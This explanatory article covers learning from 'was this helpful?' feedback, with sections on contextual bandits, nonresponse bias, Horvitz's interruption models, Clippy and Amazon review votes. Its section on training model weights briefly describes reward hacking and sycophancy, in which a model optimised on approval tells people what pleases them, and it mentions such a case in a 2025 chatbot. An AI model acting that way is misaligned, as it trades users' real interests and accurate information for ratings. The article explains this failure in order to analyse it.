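# Reinforcement learning for information prioritisation from user feedback such as "was this helpful?"

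## What a yes or no can teach a system that selects information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to receive larger numbers. Information prioritisation is the task of deciding which of many items a person should see, and when. A search engine, news feed, notification service or AI assistant combines the two when it asks its user "was this helpful?" and treats the answer as the number to increase. Specialists call a vote, a thumbs up or down, or a survey answer explicit feedback, because the user gives it on purpose. Clicks, viewing time and return visits are implicit feedback, because someone else has to infer the user's judgement from them.

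Explicit feedback is attractive because users know things that logs don't record. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues this for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Its experiments had a model revise its answers both with the user's comments and from the conversation alone. However, a system trained to collect yes answers learns to be rated helpful, which is slightly different from helping. Researchers have studied how large this difference is, and which changes to the reward reduce it, since the first such systems.

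### One card each morning, or none

An assistant might have access to a person's calendar, email and local news. Each morning, it shows either one card on the person's phone or nothing. Each card has the question "was this helpful?" below it, with yes and no buttons.

Some real products resemble the imaginary assistant. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a set of cards that ChatGPT researched overnight and delivered in the morning, and users could give each one a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks. Google introduced a similar morning list, Daily Brief, in May 2026, with feedback buttons that 9to5Google describes as "Helpful" and "Not helpful". The imaginary assistant is simpler than either product, so it is easier to see what a system can learn from the taps.

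The *situation* is all the information available to the assistant when it decides: the day, the weather, the appointments and the user's past taps. An *action* is what the assistant does, such as showing the road-closure card, showing the recipe card or staying silent. The *policy* is the rule that links situations to actions. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to maximise.

A designer has to define the reward, and small choices matter. Suppose a yes earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A card can then never do worse than showing nothing, so the assistant will learn to show something every morning. Suppose instead that a yes earns 1, a no earns -1, and *nonresponse*, the absence of any answer, earns 0. Showing nothing now beats any card that draws more noes than yeses. A designer can also subtract a fixed amount for every card to represent the *interruption cost*, what the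 user loses by being distracted, but users' answers don't reveal how large that amount should be.

Answers are also scarce. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google reported that users of a large recommendation system answered roughly 2% of its satisfaction surveys. At that rate, someone who gets a card every morning would rate about seven a year, too few to teach an assistant much about that person's mornings. Designers therefore pool answers from many users to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the reward for something no user has yet rated. Google's satisfaction model, for example, used features of the user, the item and the context (device, time of day) to predict the survey answer the user would have given. The ranking system then combined that prediction with predictions of engagement.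 With a reward model in place, the policy learns mostly from that model's predictions, so any bias in the few answers used to train it affects every card it scores.

### Trying things, and paying for it later

The simplest formal version of the morning card is a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines learns only what the one just played pays out. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) gave the definition that much later work on feeds follows in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. In each round, the algorithm observes a user, a set of available items and a list of features for each user-item pair. It picks one item, receives a payoff for that item alone, and uses the result to update its selection rule. Their setting was the front page of Yahoo, where a click counted as 1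 and no click as 0. They scored algorithms by *regret*, which is the average total payoff from making the best choice in every round, minus the payoff the algorithm received.

The important restriction is in the second step. *Meta-Learning for Contextual Bandit Exploration* (2019) describes it with the same news example, in which the system has to maximise its total reward without ever learning what a different article would have earned. Similarly, an assistant that showed the recipe this morning doesn't learn whether showing the road closure would have helped.

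This is why the system must sometimes *explore*, that is, take an action that looks second-best in order to learn about it. Say the first two people to see a new kind of card both tap no. An assistant that always picks the card with the best record will drop it at once, and since nobody sees the card again, nothing can correct the bad start. The crudest remedy is to set aside a small share of mornings, perhaps one in twenty, and choose at random on those. Li and colleagues preferred a more selective method, LinUCB. It estimates each article's chance of a click as a weighted sum of the features, then adds a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and shows the article with the highest total:

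score = estimated payoff + α × uncertainty of the estimate

Here α sets how much the system explores. An article with few relevant showings has a large uncertainty, so it gets a large bonus and a chance to be shown. As showings accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on the estimate. On a record of more than 33 million events from the Yahoo page, Li and colleagues' method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the user was, and its advantage was bigger when data were scarcer. This is good evidence that context and careful exploration raise the reward, but the clicks did not measure whether readers were better informed.

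When the system explores, on some mornings it shows the user a card that it expects to be worse. On a news page, the user might see a dull headline. If an assistant randomly withholds a warning, the user could miss a flight. A designer might reasonably forbid random withholding on days with that kind of risk, accepting that the system will then learn less about those days.

A bandit also assumes that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's situation. In *full reinforcement learning*, an action brings a reward and also changes what the system faces next, so a good policy has to count later rewards too. Suppose a marginal card has a 30% chance of a yes and a 5% chance of irritating the user into switching the cards off for good, and that this user would otherwise have given ten more yeses over the coming months. On average, showing the card gains 0.3 yeses now and loses 0.5 later. A bandit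 shows the card because it counts only the immediate gain, while a system that also counts later rewards withholds it.

Full reinforcement learning is in principle the better choice for an assistant people use for years, but it needs far more data than a bandit. If a user switches the cards off in March, the learner has to work out which of the sixty or so cards shown since New Year led to that decision, and each user provides only one such example. Bandits remain attractive because every tap is tied to one identifiable card.

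### Between the tap and the aim

Even a perfect learner, bandit or otherwise, is limited by its reward. The designer of the morning card presumably wants people to know, decide or do something better, and a tap on "yes" differs from that goal in four ways.

**Items never shown get no rating.** *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a Netflix user, who rates a film only after coming across it. Recommendation adds a feedback loop, because past ratings influence which items a user sees and rates next. The paper confirmed such a loop in public datasets of film and book ratings. Users also choose which of the items they have seen to rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) showed why ordinary testing can miss the problem. If users tend to rate what they like, the ratings held back for testing have the same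 bias as those used for training, so a model can score well on both while being wrong about the items users didn't rate. The paper's remedy was to train on items that users had picked and test on items drawn at random. Engineers later learned to use weights to correct for unequal exposure, but weights can't correct for items that were never shown.

**Most people do not answer.** The 2% response rate in Google's surveys is not unusually low. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant by 372 Google developers and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, or 2% of conversations. Missing answers skew the results when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates in Google's surveys rose with the satisfaction score, so the surveys over-represented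 happy users. Feedback can also lean negative. In what developers typed to the coding assistant, Nam and colleagues found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, perhaps because a bad answer needs a correction and a good one needs no reply. So a designer cannot assume in advance whether the missing answers would have been positive or negative.

Nonresponse can also be informative. Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, studied a voice assistant that sometimes followed a reply with "did that answer your question?". They counted yes, no, maybe and numbers as valid responses. They counted silence, irrelevant remarks and "stop" as nonresponse, although an angry "stop" clearly expresses dissatisfaction.

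Deng and Murari tested the effect of asking users for feedback in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions, on fifty thousand customers. Asking after fewer than 1% of interactions made no detectable difference to how much people used the device, or to whether they came back the next day, over periods of up to eight weeks. This supports asking occasionally, but it is little evidence about the effect of putting a question under every card. In their separate usage records, the response rate of the least active customers stopped rising at about three questions a week.

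A yes records *apparent helpfulness*, which is how useful the card seemed at the moment of the tap. The designer cares about *actual benefit*, which is how much the card improved what the person knew, decided or did, judged with full knowledge of the outcome. Nam and colleagues concede that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong, and they call this a fundamental challenge for any evaluation that relies on feedback. Collecting more answers does not solve the problem, because everyone may be sincerely reporting apparent helpfulness rather than actual benefit.

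**Effects arrive after the rating.** The user rates a card at half past seven and meets the traffic at nine. A card about a pension deadline may not help for thirty years. Early reactions can be weak predictors even over a few weeks. Among Nam's developers, the average mood of their messages in the first four weeks had a correlation of 0.15 with whether they used the assistant at all in the next four, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Continued use is only a rough sign of benefit, so first reactions may predict usefulness better or worse than this, and the study could not show which. One possible fix is to ask the user again once the outcome is known and base the reward on that *hindsight judgement* instead.

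### Two cards, a thousand showings each

A small invented example shows how these gaps combine. The assistant has two cards, and it shows each of them 1,000 times.

The first card is a road-closure warning shown to 1,000 people. It is useful to the 600 who were about to drive that way, but only 4% of them tap yes because they are busy finding another route. The other 400 had no plans to drive there and find the card a nuisance, and 10% of them tap no.

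The second card shows people how well they have been doing lately. It is useful 200 times, for example by reminding someone to continue a course of exercises. But it pleases 700 people, and 10% of them tap yes. Of the remaining 300, 5% tap no.

| | Road-closure warning | Flattering card |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times it was useful | 600 | 200 |
| Yes answers | 24 | 70 |
| No answers | 40 | 15 |
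| No answer | 936 | 915 |
| Share of yes among answers | 37.5% | 82% |
| Yes minus no, per showing | −0.016 | +0.055 |

A learner that ranks cards by their share of yes answers picks the flattering card, which helps a third as many people as the warning. Rewarding each yes and ignoring all other responses also favours the flattering card, by 70 to 24. The reward that subtracts noes is worse in one respect, because the warning scores below zero and an assistant choosing between the warning and silence would say nothing about the road. Collecting more taps would not help, because the gap of 45 percentage points is already about six times its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise. Ten times the data would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

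The standard correction for nonresponse, which Christakopoulou and colleagues used on their surveys, is to weight each answer by one over the estimated probability of getting it, so that an answer from a group that rarely replies counts for more. If the designer somehow knew that helped drivers reply 4% of the time, the 24 yeses would stand for 24 ÷ 0.04 = 600 people, and the 40 noes for 40 ÷ 0.10 = 400. The warning's approval would then be 60%, which is correct. But the same correction turns the flattering card's 70 yeses into 700 pleased people, an approval of 70%, so the card still scores higher than the warning. Even perfect knowledge of who stays silent would close only the second gap, not the third.

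In practice the designer would not have those two rates, only the overall rate at which people answered, which is 64 of the 1,000 who saw the warning. Giving all 64 the same weight of 1 ÷ 0.064 leaves the share of yes at 37.5%. Weighting works only to the extent that the system can observe what makes some people answer and others not.

Context can help a learner choose correctly. Suppose the assistant can see in the calendar who is going to drive. Among drivers, the warning gets 24 yeses and no noes. That 100% share beats the flattering card's 82%, assuming drivers respond to flattery like everyone else. The share-of-yes learner now correctly chooses the warning for drivers, the people who need it. The learner that scores yes minus no per showing still chooses flattery, because the warning scores 4 per hundred drivers and the flattering card scores 5.5. The choice of formula therefore decides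 whether drivers see the warning. Once either learner settles on flattery, the first gap also matters, because the learner stops showing the warning and gets no more taps that could bring it back.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the warning win. But the example shows that the better card can lose by a wide margin even when every user answers honestly.

### Measuring, steering and training

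The damage from such an error depends on how the taps are used, and people who talk about "learning from feedback" often fail to distinguish three uses.

Some teams use feedback to measure a system by giving half the users a new version and comparing the answers. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, but the people who reply in each group may still differ. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses this nonresponse bias, which optional answers can bring into even a well-run A/B test. A version that pleases people who like surveys can look like an improvement for everybody. Still, people review the measurements before changing the system, and they can read the conversations behind a surprising figure. Nam and colleagues recommend their mood scores mainly as a way to find exchanges worth a researcher's time. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) makes the same distinction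 in its subtitle, which calls such feedback a lens for understanding users but a noisy signal for learning. For example, a complaint may result from the user's own muddled request, or from a refusal the model was right to make.

Feedback can also change what an individual user sees. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* help page, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on cards were among the signals used to suggest later topics, along with written requests for the next day, and users could view and delete their feedback history. Google's *Daily Brief* will adapt its list to feedback by the next edition, according to the product's page. A product can do this without changing the underlying model, for example by storing the note "no more recipes" and checking it the next day. Users see the effects of their own feedback and can withdraw it, which helps them correct a mistaken tap. This is less effective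 against flattery, because a user who enjoys a flattering card has no reason to complain about it.

The third use is to change a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it produces for everyone. Companies usually have separate rules for this. For Pulse, OpenAI tied it to a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Google says in its *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, that thumbs ratings and comments help develop its machine learning technologies. Neither statement specifies how much a single rating counts, or whether it is ever used as a reward.

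The best-known way to train a model's weights on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between pieces of text and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The book describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

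An assistant that chooses between two ready-made morning cards can do no worse than pick the flattering one, but an assistant that writes its own cards and adjusts its weights after every batch of taps can arrive at cards that please 900 people in a thousand and help 50. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Sycophancy* is the form of reward hacking in which a model tells people what they like to hear, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2025 it appeared in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

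## The 1990s: weighing a message against the cost of interrupting

In the 1990s, two research groups tried to build software to decide which emails, meeting requests and tips deserved a person's attention, and when. Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory based the decision on the software's confidence in its guess about what the user wanted. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research also weighed what the user would gain from a right guess and lose from a wrong one.

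### Two thresholds for a software assistant

Maes presented the idea to a wide audience of computer scientists in the article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). An agent is a program that works like a personal assistant and gradually learns its user's habits. According to *Agents*, Brandeis University's course notes on the article, an agent could learn these habits by observing the user, receiving positive and negative feedback, taking explicit instructions, and requesting advice from other agents.

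Maes and Kozierok had already described the mechanism in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993). Their two agents, a mail clerk and a calendar manager, stored every situation they observed together with what the user did in it. For an email, the situation included the sender, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored cases, for example the closest five, and predicted the action they best supported. It also calculated its confidence in the prediction, which was high when the stored cases closely resembled the new one and agreed on the action.

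The user then set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested an action when its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed what it had done in a report. Each type of action had its own pair of thresholds, so a user could demand more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

Users could give feedback by looking through the report and telling the agent not to do something again, or by ignoring a suggestion and doing something else. Reading messages in a different order from the agent's list also counted as a mild correction. After a mistake, the agent stored the right action as a new example. It could also ask whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or a keyword, and adjust that rating.

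Maes and Kozierok listed reinforcement learning among their techniques, but the feedback mostly improved the agent's predictions of what the user would do. The agent did not estimate how valuable a suggestion was or how much stopping to read it would disrupt the user. The evidence that it worked was also thin. In a test with simulated users, seven calendar agents learned to make mostly correct predictions over several months' worth of meeting problems, and had low confidence in almost all of their errors. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people because they are less consistent. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, a related MIT project, one agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, even with the tell-me threshold as low as 0.1.

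Agents that rely on confidence alone also handle ambiguous cases badly. Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), gave the example of an email from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The user had always filed hockey messages under Hockey and nearly always filed Fleming's under David. The two actions scored 2.201 and 2.272, so an MIT-style agent would have had very little confidence in either and would probably have done nothing. Fleming and Cohen's agent could ask the user instead. It weighed how close the scores were, how important the actions were and how often it had recently bothered the user, and compared the result with a "bother threshold" that the user had set. Questions that fell short of the threshold went into a small box in the corner of the screen, where the user could open them at any time.

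### When to act on a guess

A bother threshold treats interruption as a cost, but it leaves open where the user should set it. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), supplied a way to work that out. Suppose the software has some evidence, such as the text of an email the user has just opened, and infers from it a probability *p* that the user wants a particular kind of help. It can act or wait, and the user either wants the help or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of each choice is then an average weighted by probability:

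acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The software should act when the first line is larger. To find the point where the two are equal, let B be the gain from wanted help, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let C be the loss from unwanted help, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The two lines are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × C, and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

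p* = C / (C + B)

Say that a timely reminder is worth B = 6 to someone who wants it. If the person is clearing an inbox, the cost of an unwanted reminder might be C = 2, so the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. If the person is concentrating on a report, C might be 12, and the threshold is 12/18, or about 0.67. The system should therefore show a reminder with a 40% chance of being wanted in the first case and delay it in the second. Showing it immediately would give the person an average gain of 1.2 units in the first case and an average loss of 4.8 in the second.

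Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. The morning card's reward that ignores "no" answers sets C to zero, and the one that subtracts them sets C equal to B. Both rewards fix the ratio regardless of what the user is doing.

Horvitz expected the utilities to change with circumstances. Deeper concentration makes unwanted help more disruptive, which raises the threshold for offering help. A larger screen lowers the threshold because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it, since a rushed person loses more when wanted help doesn't appear. When someone is both rushed and concentrating, the two effects oppose each other, and the net change depends on their sizes.

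A third option is for the software to ask first. Asking is usually less annoying than unwanted help but less useful than immediate help that the user wants, so it tends to be the best choice when the probability that the user wants help is moderate. Suppose that, for the person writing the report, a question has a utility of −3 if the help is unwanted and 4 if it is wanted. The software should then stay silent when that probability is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.82, and act without asking when it is higher.

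Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. The developers trained it on 500 messages that needed the calendar and 500 that did not. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment, depending on the probability. If it could not work out the exact day, it showed the relevant week, following Horvitz's principle that software should do less, but do it correctly, when unsure.

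LookOut also had to time its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that the time rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut used this curve to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, then displayed an apology and withdrew.

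In 2026 Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presented the paper to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems. The same choice arises in designing language-model assistants that can speak first.

### What a late email costs

LookOut offered one kind of help, whereas a system that announces incoming email handles messages of very different value. The user will eventually read most of them anyway, so the only benefit of an alert is that the user reads the message sooner. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel based their calculation on this benefit in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) and applied it in a family of email prototypes called Priorities.

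They first estimated how much the user loses for each hour a message goes unread. They sorted messages into classes by urgency and gave each class a constant rate of loss. A message's *expected criticality* is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability that the message belongs to each class. The value of an alert is the expected criticality multiplied by the time until the user would next check the inbox unprompted.

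The interruption cost is another weighted average. The designers assign a cost to each type of alert in each state of attention, and the system weights these costs by how likely the user is to be in each state. The alert's net value is its value minus this cost, and the system should send the alert when its net value is positive.

In an invented example, a message has a 20% chance of being urgent. Urgent messages lose 10 units of value an hour and ordinary ones lose 1, so the expected criticality is 2.8 units an hour. If the user will check the inbox in half an hour anyway, an alert now is worth 1.4 units. The system estimates a 60% chance that the user is writing, when an interruption costs 4 units, and a 40% chance that the user is browsing, when it costs 0.5. The expected cost of interrupting is 2.6 units, so the message should wait. If the user were not going to check for two hours, the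 alert would be worth 5.6 units, and the system should send it.

Horvitz and colleagues recognised that the constant rate of loss is a simplification. For example, news of a three o'clock meeting loses value quickly until three and much more slowly afterwards. They also considered putting several messages into one alert, which gives the user their combined value with a single, somewhat larger distraction. Adding the values can overstate the benefit when the messages are part of the same conversation.

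Priorities estimated urgency with a text classifier trained on about 1,500 messages that people had sorted into high and low priority. It used signs such as whether the message was sent to the user alone, the sender's place in the company hierarchy, phrases like "as soon as possible", and future dates. One of the authors then rated 200 emails received over three days on a scale from 1 to 100, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's expected criticality. This is a strong result for a system of its time, but it comes from one person who had helped to build the system. The test also covered only the urgency of the messages, so it does not show whether the alerts came at good moments.

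The user's state was harder to estimate, because people don't label their own attention through the day. Horvitz and colleagues used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. It used evidence such as calendar appointments, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the program in use, and mouse and keyboard activity to estimate the probability of states such as focused writing, browsing, a meeting in the office, casual conversation and travel. The network also estimated when the user would next check for messages, which matters because a person absorbed in a task may be both more disrupted by an interruption and slower to look at the inbox.

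Microsoft staff had been using Priorities since 1998, according to *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, a Microsoft Research overview. The version that Horvitz and colleagues described as widely distributed ranked email by urgency, played different sounds for different levels and could forward important messages to a pager or mobile phone. Only a more advanced test version made the full comparison of value and cost, and the researchers had built its network of attention by hand.

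### Lumière and the paperclip

Microsoft Office 97 introduced millions of people to a much cruder system related to this research. Its Office Assistant was an animated character, by default a paperclip soon known as Clippy, that offered help and became famous for interrupting. According to the common account, Microsoft put its researchers' artificial intelligence into Office, and it turned out to be bad at judging when people wanted help.

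The research behind it was Lumière, a project that Horvitz and others began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that watched for signs that the user was having difficulty, such as searching through several menus and then pausing. It estimated what the user needed and, separately, how likely the user was to welcome help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with a suggestion. The window had a "volume control" for adjusting the threshold, and it disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it.

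This caution came partly from an experiment. Before building the prototype, the team asked people to do spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The participants believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts often found it hard to tell what someone was trying to do, and their poor advice distracted people, who took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts took this activity as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more of the same advice. Any system that treats a user's response as evidence of good advice can make the same mistake.

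Office 97 left out most of these safeguards. Horvitz and colleagues reported that the Assistant could reason about thousands of goals but kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the most recent actions, and did not combine those actions with the words of a user's question. It also did not use Lumière's method for deciding when to offer help, and the Bayesian part produced results only when the user asked.

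According to Horvitz's own account, *Lumiere Project*, the interruptions came from a "relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team added to bring the character forward with tips. When the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that it would distract users, and they hoped that later versions would adopt their approach.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, is less generous to the researchers in *042. Clippy*, a chapter of *Hardcore Software*. He recalls that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and decisions, and he describes the feature as being as much the researchers' work as the Office team's. But the example he calls the real mistake fits Horvitz's account. When someone typed "Dear", a name and a return, the Assistant remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. This was a fixed trigger, with no visible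 estimate of whether the person wanted help. The guess about the person's goal was usually right, but the Assistant wrongly assumed that they also needed help. Lumière's designers had treated goals and needs separately.

The common story is therefore wrong about the mechanism. In 1998, while the product was still new, Horvitz and colleagues described what Office had left out, so their account is not just hindsight. However, Sinofsky may be right that the researchers' method would also have struggled in Office. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems, and nobody tested its interruption policy on Office's millions of users. Early tests of the Assistant itself were often favourable, so first impressions may not predict well what people will think of an interruption after the hundredth time.

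### Where the numbers came from

Even a working version of Lumière would have needed someone to supply the utilities. LookOut needed four to choose between acting and waiting, and two more to consider asking the user. Priorities needed many more. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* lists 12 sample states of attention, so a system with three styles of alert would need 36 interruption costs, as well as a rate of loss for each class of message. These numbers differ from person to person, and few people could put a number on the cost of a pager going off during a presentation. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that they were still developing ways to assess the costs.

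LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace. Users could also set the thresholds directly, as with Lumière's volume control. This is much easier than specifying utilities, but it implies the same judgement. Since p*/(1 − p*) equals C/B, someone who sets the threshold at 0.8 is treating unwanted help as four times as bad as wanted help is good. Most people moving a slider have no such ratio in mind, and a single setting cannot account for interruptions being worse an hour before a deadline than on a quiet afternoon.

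The probabilities, by contrast, could be learned. LookOut continually recorded which messages led its user to open the calendar, and used this to improve its later predictions. It was reasonable to hope that the utilities could be learned from users' reactions too. If people dismiss alerts when writing and open them when browsing, a system could learn the difference without asking anyone for 36 numbers.

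A user's reaction to an alert is hard to interpret because it depends on several things at once. A user who dismisses an alert may have found the message useless, or useful but badly timed, and a system that confuses the two will either hide good information or keep sending it at bad moments. If the system withholds an alert, it gets no reaction at all.

*Intelligent Software* (Maes, 1995) had already described a way to do without utilities, in an experiment with programs that searched a database for articles. Owners rated their programs, the best-rated ones "bred" to produce the next generation, and each generation matched its owner's interests more closely. The ratings replaced explicit estimates of an article's worth and an interruption's cost. Maes also asked whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach their owners better ones, and, if the latter, who would define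 "better".

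## 1998 to 2016: ranking by helpfulness votes and clicks

Each article-finding program in Maes's experiment learned from one owner. A large website can instead pool the reactions of millions of users to decide what everybody sees first. Amazon did this with customer reviews by asking "Was this review helpful to you?" under each one, with Yes and No buttons.

### Amazon asks its customers

Amazon at first listed reviews by date. Its product pages showed ten, so each new review pushed an older one out of sight, even when the older one was better. According to Jared Spool, in *The Magic Behind Amazon’s 2.7 Billion Dollar Question*, paying editors to pick the best reviews would have been expensive, and customers might have suspected them of favouring profitable products. Amazon instead let customers choose, moving the three reviews they found most helpful to the top and trying to include both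 favourable and critical ones. Amazon still offers a "Top reviews" order, based on what other shoppers found most helpful.

Spool, who co-founded a school for designers, credited the question "was this helpful?" with $2.7 billion of extra sales a year. After watching people shop, he estimated that promoting helpful reviews raised sales of books, music and films by a fifth. These estimates are rough and count only sales, so they leave out the value of reviews that help people avoid a bad purchase. Very few customers voted, and Spool put the number at about one in 7,300 buyers for the last Harry Potter novel.

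The votes also rewarded the people who wrote the reviews. An Amazon patent, *Creating an incentive to author useful item reviews*, describes a public ranking of reviewers and gives one possible formula for their scores:

score = 2(A + B + C) − (D + E)

A is the number of a person's reviews with at least 3 helpful votes, and B is the number with at least 10. C is the number with at least 3 helpful votes that were also the first review of their product. D and E are the numbers of reviews with at least 3 and at least 10 more unhelpful votes than helpful ones. A review with 10 helpful votes and 12 unhelpful ones therefore earns four points and loses none, even though most voters marked it unhelpful. The ranking also rewards people for writing many reviews and for writing them early.

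### What the votes measured

In *Low-Quality Product Review Detection in Opinion Summarization*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2007) compared Amazon's helpfulness votes with a stricter standard. They collected 23,141 reviews of digital cameras. For half of these reviews, more than 90% of the votes were "helpful". One review received 40 helpful votes out of 40, although it was mostly about a lens fault and described the camera's features only briefly.

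Two annotators then graded 4,909 of the reviews by how fully and convincingly they covered the product. The votes and the grades differed on which review was better in about 45% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. A third person, who had seen neither ranking, judged 100 of the disputed pairs and sided with the annotators on 85. A fourth person also sided with the annotators on 85.

However, Amazon had never told voters what "helpful" meant. In *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) pointed out that voters may have used a different standard. A one-line review that points out a serious mistake in another review can be very useful to a shopper but would get a low grade for completeness.

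Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues examined whether helpfulness votes depended on anything besides a review's text. They gathered more than four million reviews of about 675,000 books and focused on the million or so with at least ten votes. For each review, they calculated the share of voters who found it helpful and compared the reviewer's star rating with the book's average. The share fell steadily as the rating moved away from the average, and it fell more for ratings slightly below the average than for ratings slightly above it.

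People who agree with the majority may write better reviews. To test this, the researchers compared 8,313 pairs of nearly identical reviews that people had posted to different products. One reviewer warned that a set of songs for learning Chinese would cause a "skull splitting migraine", and 26 of 30 voters found this helpful. When the same complaint was posted about the Korean version, 7 of 11 voters found it helpful. Across the pairs, the copy whose star rating was closer to its product's average tended to get the larger share of helpful votes.

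The copied reviews show that text quality alone can't explain the votes. They don't quite prove that voters were biased, because the same harsh words may be fair to one book and unfair to another, and the study had no independent measure of the books' quality.

On books that divided readers, reviews with ratings near the book's average got a smaller share of helpful votes than reviews with somewhat higher or lower ratings. If voters were following the majority, reviews near the average should have done best. The pattern fits a model in which people vote for reviews close to their own opinion, and readers are split between a larger group who liked the book and a smaller group who didn't. Amazon's British and German sites showed the same pattern. In Japan, critical reviews of divisive books did better than favourable ones, which would fit the model if critics were the larger group there. Helpful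 votes therefore partly reflect agreement, even though a shopper may learn more from a review they disagree with.

### How an early lead grows

Helpfulness votes influence which reviews people read, and so which reviews get more votes. For cameras with at least 50 reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the top review averaged more than 250 helpful votes and the second more than 140, with a steep fall after that. Reviews from the first months after a camera's release also had more votes, because shoppers had had longer to see them.

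Suppose two reviews are equally good, and 70% of voters find each of them helpful. One appears a week earlier and gets the top place, where 100 people a month vote on it, while only 10 vote on the other. After a month, the first has 70 helpful votes out of 100 and the second has 7 out of 10. Amazon's ranking also depended on the number of votes, so the first review keeps its place, and the gap grows by another 63 helpful votes the next month.

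Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, modelled this process in two steps. A person first picks a review to vote on, with a probability proportional to

(1 / (1 + rank))^τ

where τ measures how much rank matters. If τ is 1, the top review gets five times as many voters as the ninth, and if τ is 2, it gets 25 times as many. The person then votes yes or no, depending on the review's quality, its length and the votes already on display.

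Lee and colleagues fitted the model to daily records of 363 Amazon products and to 82 question-and-answer forums. Amazon's voters were more sensitive to rank than voters on any of the forums, but also more willing to vote against the majority.

In this model, the order of the votes matters as well as the total. The model rates a review with three noes followed by three yeses above one with the same votes in reverse, because the first review won people over despite its bad start. On a real site, however, the three early noes might push that review onto the second page, where few people would see it and it might never get the yeses.

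Voting corrects some mistakes. Spool noted that a promoted review collects more votes, so its share of helpful votes falls if many readers disagree with its promotion. But a good review near the bottom has too few readers to rise this way. Kellogg Insight's *Leveling Up the Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2026) describes a proposal to predict which new reviews will be helpful and show them prominently before they have any votes. This is a form of exploration, as in bandit algorithms.

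### Clicks and where people look

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, which are far more plentiful than votes. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. In the first experiment, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more. They paid much less attention to results they had to scroll down to see. This is *position bias*, in which an item's place on the page affects the feedback it gets, regardless of its quality.

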